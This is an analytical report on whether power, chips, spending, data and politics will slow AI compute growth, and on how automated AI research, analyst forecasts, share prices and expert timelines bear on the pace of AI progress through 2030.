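By late 2025 AI data centres could draw tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York State uses at peak demand. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* finds that computing per watt has improved about as fast as computing per dollar, so a dollar's worth of chips still needs about as much electricity as before. Demand for power therefore grows about as fast as spending on chips. If demand started at 30 gigawatts in late 2025 and grew 70% a year, it would reach almost 150 gigawatts by the end of 2028.

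Construction times could slow the growth of compute. A large data centre usually takes one to two years to build, and large American power plants have taken two to six. A developer that relies on the grid must also wait for the utility to study the connection and often to strengthen its lines. In 2025, manufacturers of large transformers and gas turbines already had years of orders to fill. The supply of electricians also grows slowly, because an American apprenticeship lasts four or five years, so higher pay at first mainly draws electricians away from other building work.

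Developers can avoid some of these delays by generating power on site, spreading work over several data centres or building abroad. xAI, now SpaceXAI, finished the first stage of its Colossus data centre in 122 days. Since August 2024, the record for compute at one site has doubled every seven months, by Epoch AI's count, and the record for power has doubled every ten months, according to its *AI data centers*. The best-funded developers set these records, and smaller companies may face much longer delays.

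The supplies of power and chips also affect each other. A company orders fewer chips if it doubts it will have enough electricity, which gives chipmakers less reason to expand. When power then becomes available, there aren't enough chips. This may partly explain why Microsoft still named energy as its main concern in late 2025, while OpenAI said a few months later that its problem had become chips.

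### How have the forecasts of 2025 held up?

In 2025 Epoch AI argued that long lead times would slow the growth of compute even if investors had plenty of money. It reasoned that investors would not risk a trillion dollars at once on uncertain returns. They would pay for a tenfold expansion, see what it earned and then decide on the next. Each expansion takes longer than the one before. A lab can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately and buy tens of thousands in about six months, but it may need one to two years for a new data centre and four to five years for a new chip factory.

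Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait. OpenAI was then using about $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but the longer waits would delay this until about 2035.

So far, labs have ordered more compute without waiting to see returns. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the previous year's amount, and Anthropic committed to hundreds of billions of dollars of future capacity. Chipmakers did wait for proof of demand, and the shortage of 2026 followed. Epoch AI was right that long lead times matter, but has so far been wrong about which companies would hold back.

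Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, was more optimistic and argued that compute could keep growing at its recent pace until 2030 as long as investment did. The largest models would then use about 1,000 times as much training compute as those of 2025, on clusters costing about $200 billion. It forecast that the world's installed capacity would grow 2.3-fold a year, and actual growth has been faster. It also noted that a single frontier training run used only about 2.5% of installed capacity. Training runs could therefore keep growing quickly for several years after growth in total compute slowed, if labs gave them a larger share.

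Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) argues that compute would grow much more slowly once investment stopped growing. Nesov calculates that between 2022 and 2026 the compute of the largest training systems rose about 3.55-fold a year, while their cost rose 2.35-fold a year. If cost kept rising at that rate, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which he considers barely plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thinks nobody would pay unless AI had become a transformative commercial success. With spending flat, compute would grow only as fast as chips improve, which he puts at 1.4-fold a year. On these estimates, training compute would rise about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

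A commenter replied that growth would slow less than this, to about 1.56-fold a year, because chip factories would keep expanding and Nvidia's profit margins would shrink. The same increase would then take about 17 years instead of 22. Nesov answered that lower margins would bring only a one-time gain of about three years. By either estimate, growth after the slowdown is less than half as fast as before.

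*AI in 2030* assumes that investment keeps growing, and Nesov allows that it might if AI earns enough, so the two forecasts are closer than their titles suggest. At Anthropic, at least, revenue has grown faster than the threefold a year that *AI in 2030* assumed. But analysts expect the hyperscalers' capex to level off after 2027, about a year before Nesov's date.

### Will labs run out of text?

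Nesov also expected labs to run short of training text at about the same time. Many recent models are sparse, meaning they use only a small part of their parameters for each token. This saves compute but requires more data. Nesov estimates that a very sparse model may need 240 training tokens for each parameter it uses, compared with about 20 for an older design such as Chinchilla.

Nesov expected OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, to manage a training run of about 4 × 10²⁷ operations in 2026. Such a run would need about 400 trillion tokens of text, but the largest datasets that developers had disclosed by 2025 contained about 40 trillion. Training on the same text five times works nearly as well as having five times as much, so repeating a dataset of that size would be equivalent to having almost 200 trillion tokens. The run Nesov projects for 2028 would need 1,400 trillion, and additional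 repetition would bring much smaller gains.

A shortage of text would make larger pretraining runs less worthwhile, but it would not reduce the number of chips that labs can use. Labs would move compute to video, to running models for customers or to reinforcement learning, in which models generate much of their own training data. Nesov doubted that reinforcement learning could teach models much that pretraining had not. The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 make his view harder to believe, at least where a computer can check the answers.

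### Local opposition, export rules and plans to slow down

Governments and labs could also slow the growth of compute on purpose. People who live near proposed data centres often object to the noise, the water use and the prospect of higher electricity bills. The Democrats' victory in the November 2026 midterm elections raised the possibility of national restrictions. Reuters named that possibility among investors' worries when the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% on November 5, although investors were also worried about financing and returns.

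The 2026 midterm elections are unlikely to affect compute much in 2027. The new Congress does not meet until January 2027, the president supports the industry and can veto bills that would restrict it, and much of the capacity due that year is already under construction. States and counties, which control most permits, could act sooner. When one county refuses a project, the developer usually moves it elsewhere, but refusals in many places would lengthen the wait for sites with enough power.

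Export rules mostly change who gets the chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has changed the rules several times. CNAS, which favours strict controls, notes that even older chips for China use the same scarce factory capacity as new ones. When uncertainty about the rules held up sales of the H200 in March 2026, Nvidia moved some of its TSMC capacity to newer chips for American customers. Stricter rules can therefore increase American labs' compute during a shortage, but if supply caught up with demand, they would only reduce chipmakers' sales.

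Export controls have slowed China's compute growth but have not cut off its supply of advanced chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in chips with the computing power of 660,000 H100s, about a third of China's compute, though the true number could be less than half or more than twice that.

Some people inside the labs want to slow AI development. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asks the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him, according to Axios. The Nasdaq reached its record on October 6, so any alarm this caused among investors didn't last.

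In November, Amodei published a more detailed plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He opposes a general pause but wants outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model is used to help build the next one. Later that month, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise each limit only once they have adequate safeguards.

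These proposals would slow the development of models, but none of them limits the number of chips. A lab whose compute quadruples every year would have about 40% more after a 90-day wait, and could use its chips to serve customers in the meantime. A long ban on large training runs would do more to slow the growth of compute. In the first half of 2026, about two-thirds of Anthropic's compute spending went on training, research and its own use of its models, and a lab that could not use its chips for such work might order fewer. Such a ban looks unlikely soon, because David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture".

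### Which limit comes first?

| Limit | Time needed to expand | When it is likely to slow compute |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | Several years | Now, and probably until at least 2028 |
| Advanced logic chips | Two to five years | Now, with some relief from late 2027 |
| Growth in spending | Depends on revenue and investors | From 2027, if analysts are right |
| Power and construction | One to six years | Now in some places, perhaps generally from 2028 |
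| Labs' share of world compute | Cannot exceed 100% | Gradually, until about 2029 |
| Text data | No quick way to produce more | Around 2028, for pretraining only |
| Laws and agreements | Not applicable | Impossible to date |

The table omits advanced packaging because TSMC has expanded it fastest, but packaging could become the tightest limit again if memory and logic production catch up.

The top of the ranking is fairly secure because chip buyers, chipmakers and outside analysts all describe a shortage, and high rents for old chips are further evidence of one. Memory probably ranks above logic because AI already uses nearly all the world's HBM but can still take logic capacity from phones. Financing has no row of its own because it has not yet held back the largest companies, but if revenue weakened, it would quickly become one of the limits on spending.

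The order of these limits after 2027 is much less certain. The tightest limit has changed several times in three years, and chipmakers could change it again by building too much capacity. In October, a Chinese memory maker's announcement of a new design sent its rivals' shares down sharply, though they soon recovered.

A limit can also slow growth without coming close to stopping it. The world's compute has grown about 2.6-fold in a year despite the memory shortage. Capacity for some work may have grown faster than raw computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents, which depends heavily on memory and on connections between chips, grew 4.6-fold over the same period.

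## How much would AI progress slow if compute growth slowed?

More compute lets a lab train larger models and run more experiments to find better methods. If compute grew more slowly, training runs would eventually have to grow more slowly too. The effect on methods is less clear, because researchers might need fewer experiments if they had better ideas or AI agents to help them.

How much AI progress would slow depends on whether algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that give the same performance with less compute, slowed too. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much compute each year, that investment in AI hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and that algorithmic progress has added at least another factor of three. Together, these make "effective compute" grow about 11-fold a year, so a tenfold increase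 takes 11 months. If investment stopped growing but algorithmic progress continued at the same rate, a tenfold increase would take 18 months. If algorithmic progress slowed in proportion to the growth of compute, it would take 37 months.

### Compute after spending levels off

Compute keeps growing for years after spending levels off. How fast it grows depends on how long chips last and how quickly they improve. Suppose chips last five years and each dollar buys 1.5 times as much compute as the year before. A company's spending has grown about 1.7-fold a year, so the compute it buys has grown about 2.5-fold a year, which is also Epoch AI's estimate for total sales of AI chips since 2024. The company bought about 3, about 6, 16 and 40 units of compute in the past four years. It buys 100 this year and spends the same amount every year from then on.

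| Years of flat spending | Compute bought that year | Total in use | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 165 | 2.50-fold |
| 1 | 150 | 312 | 1.89-fold |
| 2 | 225 | 531 | 1.70-fold |
| 3 | 338 | 853 | 1.61-fold |
| 4 | 506 | 1,319 | 1.55-fold |
| 5 | 759 | 1,978 | 1.50-fold |

If a company's spending on chips levelled off while chips kept improving 1.5-fold a year, it would have 12 times as much compute after five years, compared with almost 100 times if its spending had kept growing. Its compute growth would eventually slow to 1.5-fold a year, matching the rate at which chips improve. If chips improved by only 30% a year, its compute would rise sevenfold in five years. If they didn't improve at all, its compute would triple in four years and then stay the same, because each year's purchases would only replace the chips that wore out.

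### A model of time horizons and compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that algorithmic progress itself depends on compute. Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and E is the compute a lab uses for experiments. A measures how good the lab's methods are, scaled so that doubling A is as useful as doubling training compute. The second equation gives how fast A improves. In it, λ measures how much more experiments speed up research, and β measures how quickly good ideas become harder to find.

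Because ideas become harder to find, a lab that uses the same amount of compute for experiments every year makes smaller and smaller percentage gains. In the long run, the efficiency of its methods (A) grows at λ/β times the growth rate of its experiment compute (E). With λ/β at 0.95, an estimate for OpenAI, methods become 3.7 times as efficient each year if experiment compute quadruples annually, and 1.9 times as efficient if it doubles.

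Growth in training compute and progress in methods therefore slow together. Time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates between 2019 and 2025, and Whitfill and colleagues show that in their model this makes the two growth rates proportional, so halving the growth rate of compute halves that of the time horizon. Because growth compounds, compute that grew fourfold a year would then grow twofold, and a time horizon that doubled every seven months would double every 14.

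The researchers tested part of their model on two families of open AI models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family use nearly the same methods but different amounts of training compute. The researchers' model predicts that every tenfold increase in compute lengthens the time horizon by the same factor in both families, and this was roughly true. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, or 95% after allowing for differences in how much training data each model had for its size. Meta, for example, trained Llama models of every size on the same text, so the smaller ones had more data relative to their size. By that slope, ten times the training compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

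The test holds methods fixed, so it can't show whether methods improve more slowly when labs have less compute for experiments, which is the assumption that produces the long delays. The researchers also had to infer most of the time horizons from other test scores, and the gains levelled off slightly in the largest models.

The same slope can be used to estimate algorithmic progress. A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3-fold a year, which requires effective compute to grow about 14-fold. Training compute grew about fourfold, so better methods must have accounted for the remaining factor of about 3.5. This estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 37.

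Whitfill and colleagues forecast delays using OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. In their forecast, a time horizon of one month at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. More distant milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown. For example, if the time horizon doubled every seven months for the next four doublings and every 14 months after that, a milestone six doublings away would arrive 14 months late, and one 12 doublings away would arrive 56 months late.

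If the levelling off in the largest models is real, the delays would be longer. AI models would reach a one-week time horizon at 50% reliability seven years late instead of two.

### OpenAI's spending since the forecast

The projections came from a September 2025 article in The Information, *OpenAI's $350 billion computing cost problem*. OpenAI has since planned to spend around $750 billion through 2030, about twice as much, though the two totals may not cover the same years or costs. It planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026, triple the previous year's amount. The slowdown has therefore not begun, so nobody can yet check the predicted delays.

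A larger total may not make the later slowdown milder, because large early increases leave less room for growth afterwards. If the $750 billion covers 2026 to 2030 and spending triples again in 2027, the $550 billion left for 2028 to 2030 allows spending to grow only about 10% a year. If spending doubles in 2027 instead, it can grow about 40% a year afterwards. With chips improving 1.5-fold annually, OpenAI's compute would then grow 1.7-fold to 2.1-fold a year instead of fourfold. According to the model, OpenAI's time horizon would take two to three times as long to double as before. OpenAI could avoid this by raising its plans again, if its revenue and investors allow.

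Recent progress fits the model less well. OpenAI's compute has grown at a steady rate since 2023, but time horizons have grown much faster since mid-2024 than before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of labs' compute. A one-time jump of that kind could fit the model. A lasting acceleration would mean that something besides compute, most likely AI, was speeding up research.

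### Can automated research make up for missing compute?

In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%. They succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor training runs, but 25% of requests to write code for running finished models. Some of the improvement may come from researchers delegating different tasks, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes. People still supplied most of the main ideas behind OpenAI's latest models.

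Anthropic provides stronger evidence that AI is speeding up research as a whole. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It found that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, on a broad index of tests. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR's best guess is that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. Anthropic removed most of the evidence for that figure from the public version of the assessment, so outsiders can't check it.

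A speed-up of this size could offset a severe slowdown in compute growth. Genewein and colleagues' figures imply that methods would have to improve 7.5-fold a year, instead of threefold, to make up for flat spending. If overall progress were 1.9 times as fast without faster growth in compute, methods would be improving by even more than that. But METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were only 1.3-fold, which would not quite make up for flat spending.

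But Anthropic achieved this while its compute was growing quickly. METR ruled out an acceleration in that growth as the cause, but this doesn't show that Anthropic could have done the same without the growth. Agents that suggest ten times as many experiments are much less useful if a lab has no chips to run them on. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw no sign that a lack of compute for experiments would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. However, its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and Anthropic expects large deliveries of new chips in 2027.

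OpenAI's experience is just as hard to interpret. Its earlier report, *Research acceleration* (2026), reports that experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company's compute had also grown significantly. OpenAI expects that compute may matter more as agents remove other bottlenecks.

A lab with plenty of AI researchers might also struggle to coordinate them. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a July 2026 report by Phil Trammell, argues that research depends on whichever is scarcer: raw inputs such as researchers and compute, or "parallelization technology", the ability to divide up work, coordinate it and combine the results. If a lab could run a million AI researchers but usefully coordinate only 10,000, the other 990,000 would add nothing. Losing some of them to a compute shortage would hardly slow its research, but adding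 more would not make up for experiments the lab could not run.

Trammell thinks coordination has rarely been the main limit in the past, so this is a prediction about a situation that no lab has yet faced. But experiments with many agents show early signs of it. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam reviews these experiments and finds that many agents solve problems faster, but that the benefit diminishes very quickly on harder problems. In an earlier essay, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam estimates that AI's contribution to its own improvement would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Offsetting a slowdown in compute growth would require less than that, because compute would still be growing.

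### How far can researchers replace experiments?

The disagreement is largely about the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, which measures how easily a lab can make up for a shortage of one with more of the other. Suppose labour initially accounts for 67% of research input and compute for 33%, an estimate for OpenAI that Whitfill and colleagues cite. The table shows what happens if a lab gets 100 times as many equally good researchers but no more compute.

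| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in effective research | With unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3-fold | 3-fold |
| 1 | 22-fold | No limit |
| 2 | 49-fold | No limit |

Whitfill and colleagues leave researchers out of their main model. When they include researchers, with an elasticity of 1, halving the growth of compute slows the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because OpenAI's staff has grown only 1.6-fold a year. The number of AI agents could grow much faster. By the same formula, if compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, the research workforce would have to grow about 6.7-fold a year to keep time horizons growing at their old pace.

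OpenAI's agents did 11 times as much work per researcher in October 2026 as in May, well above the 6.7-fold annual growth in the research workforce needed to offset slower compute growth. But an hour of an agent's work may be worth much less than an hour of a researcher's, and agents use compute themselves. The workforce would also have to keep growing at that rate every year, and with an elasticity of 0.5, even that would not be enough for long.

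There are no good measurements of how much AI progress would slow if compute growth slowed. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* describes the data and assumptions behind the debate as shakier than most people realise, and recommends experiments. For example, a lab could give similar teams the same agents but different amounts of compute, and compare the improvements they find.

*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answers were 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its staff. Losing compute therefore seems to hurt more than losing the same share of colleagues, which suggests that compute matters more than the 33% in the example.

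The answers also imply a modest benefit from agents. A team that lost 30% of its compute should still get at least 70% as much done. If losing the agents would reduce output by no more than losing that compute, the agents raise the team's output by at most 43%. People may answer hypothetical questions carelessly, but OpenAI's test results also point to a smaller speed-up than Anthropic's. On OpenAI's internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, progress has been 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch AI estimates 14 points a year since late 2024.

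At Anthropic, users of the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, yet the company's models improved only about twice as fast. Workers often overestimate how much AI helps them, which probably explains part of the gap. Kwa (2026), of METR, starts instead from an eightfold increase in the code Anthropic's staff produce and concludes that, if the code is as good as before, coding agents have at least doubled each researcher's output. If output per researcher has much more than doubled, something other than labour is limiting progress, possibly compute for experiments.

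Judgement is another constraint on AI research. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test in which two agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer questions from unpublished AI papers. Both abandoned promising ideas because of results from poor data, and finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. The papers' original authors rejected the agents' work. Neither agent failed for lack of compute, though two cases are a small sample.

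Better judgement about which experiments to run would let labs learn more from each one, but the compute this can save is limited. If one experiment in ten leads to something useful, a researcher who always picked the right one would need only a tenth of the compute. That saving equals about 20 months of fourfold annual growth, and a lab can make it only once. It could still be valuable if it came as compute growth slowed. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, around when its 2025 projections showed its compute growth slowing.

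## What do forecasters expect, and how good is their record?

Wall Street analysts have forecast a sharp slowdown in AI spending every year since 2024, and each time the companies have spent far more than expected. According to Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025), the average forecast at the start of both 2024 and 2025 implied that hyperscalers' capex would grow about 20% that year, but it grew more than 50% both times.

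### How the forecasts for 2026 changed

The forecasts for 2026 were even further off. The table combines figures from Barton's *Underestimating the AI Capex Cycle*, Goldman Sachs, Finviz's *AI Overdrive* and the asset manager American Century (2026). American Century's figures cover seven companies. The last row is Vanguard's total, which is still partly an estimate.

| Date of forecast | Capex in 2026 | Growth from 2025 |
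|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 (Barton) | about $314bn | negative, given what the companies went on to spend in 2025 |
| October 2025 (Goldman Sachs) | $465bn | about 13% |
| December 2025 (Goldman Sachs) | $527bn | about 28% |
| January 2026 (Finviz) | $540bn | about 31% |
| After the January results (Finviz) | $667bn | 62% |
| May 2026 (American Century) | $775bn | 78% |
| Outcome (Vanguard) | $777bn | 87% |

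At the start of 2025, analysts expected the companies to spend about $100 billion less in 2026 than they actually spent in 2025.

The most pessimistic forecast came from the research firm Futuriom. *Why Hyperscaler Capex Could Drop in 2026* (Jander, 2025) predicted a fall of 20-30%, and put the drop at up to 27% if capex returned to its historical share of revenue. Capex had averaged 11-16% of revenue over the previous four years and was about to pass 22%. Cutting it from 22% to 16% of an unchanged revenue would reduce spending by 27%. Futuriom counted Alibaba and left out Oracle, but the choice of companies makes little difference to an error this large.

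Some forecasters saw that the consensus was too low. In August 2025 it was just over $400 billion for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, and analysts at Roth Capital Partners called it conservative, as Nguyen and Bary (2025) reported. The four companies now plan to spend $720-740 billion. Goldman Sachs concluded from earlier investment booms that spending in 2026 could exceed the December consensus by as much as $200 billion, but even that would have been $50 billion too low. In January the bank's strategists expected spending to beat the consensus but still thought that growth would slow in 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Growth instead rose from 73% to 87%.

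The best early estimate came a month later, after the companies had announced their plans. *Hyperscaler Capex 2026* (Chalfin and Pugh, 2026) predicted about $750 billion for the top five companies, within 4% of Vanguard's total.

### Why did analysts keep expecting a slowdown?

Analysts rely heavily on what companies tell them. The consensus forecast for 2026 rose by $127 billion in a single earnings season, and Barton describes analysts as "playing catch-up" with each announcement. But companies usually give figures only for the current year. For later years, analysts have to choose a growth rate themselves, and a gradual return to normal growth looks safe. Jander's forecast explicitly assumed such a return.

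An average also hides disagreement about whether a boom will continue. Suppose capex will either rise 70% next year or fall 30%. If analysts consider both equally likely, their average forecast is growth of 20%, which is sure to be wrong. Forecasts made this way will be too low every year until the boom ends, and then much too high.

The record is therefore weaker evidence of bias than it seems. Even if spending were equally likely to rise or fall each year, it would rise three years in a row one time in eight. The analysts were probably too cautious, but their errors mainly show that analysts can't tell when a slowdown will come, not that one never will.

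### What analysts expect now

The consensus forecast that Vanguard collects puts spending at $1.1 trillion in 2027, which implies growth of about 42%, and at about the same level each year to 2030. It includes a dip in 2029 that would count as the end of the investment boom by this report's test, but because the figures are rounded, the dip could be anything from almost nothing to $200 billion. ING also expects spending to level off.

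Forecasts of total spending for the rest of the decade are similar. S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) gives a consensus of $5.3 trillion in further capex by 2030 for five hyperscalers, which spent $1.1 trillion in the past five years. Goldman Sachs expects more than $5 trillion from only four companies, according to investingLive (2026). The bank's economists expect a gentler slowdown than Vanguard's consensus, with AI investment rising from 1.8% of US GDP in 2026 to 2.5% in 2027 and 2.8% in 2028. If GDP grows 5% a year before adjusting for inflation, investment would grow about 46% in 2027 and 18% in 2028.

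Analysts have already raised their forecasts of hyperscaler spending in 2027. iTiger's *The AI Spending Boom is Outrunning Wall Street Estimates* reports that their estimate for Alphabet alone rose from $82 billion to $301 billion. They may have to raise their forecasts again, because in the past three years the hyperscalers spent 30-44% more than the consensus at the start of the year implied. If they did so again in 2027, they would spend $1.4-1.6 trillion.

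The companies would have more trouble paying for this capex than in previous years. In December 2025 Goldman Sachs thought a lack of supplies or of investor appetite was more likely to limit capex than a lack of cash. Since then, capex has overtaken the cash from the companies' operations. If that cash grew 29% again, it would reach about $935 billion in 2027. The companies would then need another $165 billion from savings, lenders and shareholders to cover capex of $1.1 trillion, or $565 billion to cover $1.5 trillion.

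Christopher Wood of Jefferies thinks the boom may peak much earlier than the companies' plans suggest. According to NDTV Profit, he points to lenders' growing caution and to weakness in the older businesses that pay for the data centres. Alphabet's search revenue grew 12% in the third quarter, down from 19% in the first, and Amazon's online shops grew only 2%. The argument is reasonable, but one or two quarters are weak evidence of a lasting decline, and cloud revenue is growing much faster. Wood also gives no date for the peak, so his forecast is hard to check.

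Politics could cause a slowdown that financial models miss. After the midterm elections, analysts at the Swiss bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put about 30% of the US data-centre capacity due in 2028 at risk of delay, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026).

### Share prices as a forecast

Share prices are another forecast of AI companies' profits, made by investors who lose money when they are wrong. In the autumn of 2026 that forecast became much more pessimistic. *$1 trillion tech wipeout* (Financial Express) reports that seven of the largest technology companies lost over $1 trillion of market value on November 5, when the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%. *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the PHLX index of chip companies lost 25% over October and November, the first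 time since 2008 that it had fallen more than 10% in two consecutive months. By the end of November the index was 35.5% below its June record but still 33% higher than at the start of the year.

*Chip Stocks Surge, SanDisk Jumps Over 10%* (Chen, 2026) reports that the index rose 14% on November 23, when Jensen Huang returned as Nvidia's chief executive, then lost 8.5% over the next two days. These swings were too large to reflect changes in anyone's estimate of world demand for chips over those three days.

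Anthropic went public on November 19 at $83 a share. The shares closed that day at just over $97, up 17%, as American share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Within a week, Anthropic's shares had fallen to $73.85. They then recovered to a record $122.18 on December 3, which valued the company at about $1.63 trillion, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*.

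As a rough calculation, suppose investors who pay such a price want a return of 10% a year and expect no dividends for ten years. Anthropic would then have to be worth $4.2 trillion in 2036. If investors at that time pay 25 times yearly profit, and profit is a quarter of revenue, the company would need about $680 billion of revenue. That is roughly eight times its run-rate in November and would require growth of 24% a year. Investors who paid the record price were therefore counting on many years of growth, but at a much slower rate than in 2026.

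Prices also fall when investors want a higher return, as in Pástor and Veronesi's model. If investors wanted 14% instead of 10%, Anthropic's shares would be worth 30% less with the same expected revenue. Investors had good reason to want higher returns in late 2026. The US government was paying about 5% on ten-year bonds, and traders were almost certain that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates in December, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026).

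Comparing companies can help separate these causes. Higher interest rates should hurt most technology shares, and lower demand for AI should hurt most chipmakers. But in November Nvidia's shares fell 25%, while Broadcom's fell less than 1%. Both companies depend on AI, so much of Nvidia's fall probably came from its own problems, including the scandal around Huang.

The news about OpenAI's revenue pushed down Oracle's shares on December 4, but Anthropic's rose 4.1%, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026). If investors had concluded that demand for AI was weakening everywhere, Anthropic's shares should have fallen too. Investors may instead have concluded that OpenAI was losing customers to Anthropic. Anthropic's shares may also have risen because the company was about to join the Nasdaq 100, which obliges funds that track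 the index to buy them.

A share price can also fall a long way simply because it was very high. In late November, the chip designer AMD traded about 42% below its October record, according to International Business Times' *AMD Stock Tumbles 8% For A Second Straight Day* (2026). Its sales had grown 45% in a year, and it expected growth of more than 80% in 2027. But after the first day of that week's fall, investors were still paying 89 times the past year's earnings, which makes sense only if profits grow enormously.

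Falls in AI shares have been poor predictors of lower spending. Investing News Network (2026) describes sell-offs in February and March, June, July and September 2026, and the companies kept increasing their capex throughout. The autumn fall was deeper and lasted longer. It also came when the hyperscalers had begun to need outside money, so lower share prices could now affect what they build. Any effect would take time to appear. Analysts at JPMorgan Chase, cited by Chen, note that changes in demand often take several quarters to show up in companies' accounts.

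### Forecasts of AI capability

Forecasters disagree much more about AI capability than about capex, partly because they are predicting different things.

| Forecaster | What has to happen | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 2050 (median) |
| Superforecasters on the same panel | The same | 2047 (median) |
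| Dwarkesh Patel | AI is at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | 2040 (median) |

The first two forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In April and May 2026, the institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with an excellent record of predicting events. Its definition requires AI to be able to do at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, so a single occupation below that threshold would delay the date.

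The dates also assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists, which the median expert considers 80% likely. On that assumption, experts see a 25% chance of it happening by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Allowing for the chance that it doesn't happen before 2100, the overall probability is roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

The panel's short-term forecasts have already proved too cautious. When the survey began, the best model's time horizon at 80% reliability was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which implies a doubling about every seven months, the pace before mid-2024. METR measured 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos on May 8, before the survey closed. Experts also expected the figure to reach eight hours by 2030. Starting from 3.1 hours, it would get there in less than a year at either the old pace or the faster recent one.

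This error is in the same direction as the analysts' errors about capex, but it is weaker evidence about 2050, because the experts could be too cautious about programming and still be right about other jobs.

Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, used to be one of the best-known sceptics of short timelines. In early 2026 he thought AI better than any human expert was probably most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects it by 2030. He thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and then make a great deal of further progress in a single year.

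His main reason is AI's progress in mathematics. In 2024 models could barely solve problems from a high-school competition, and in autumn 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in the field, in 88 hours. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who objects that there is very little evidence AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. He replies that AI labs don't need those abilities. Unlike mathematicians, who want to understand ideas, he argues, labs mostly want to know whether a new method trains a better model, and they can find that out by persistent trial and error.

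The comparison is imperfect because checking a proof takes little computing power, while a lab may have to train a large model to find out whether a method works at full scale. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel also accepts that today's models can't learn on the job as people do. His forecast depends on automated researchers solving that problem.

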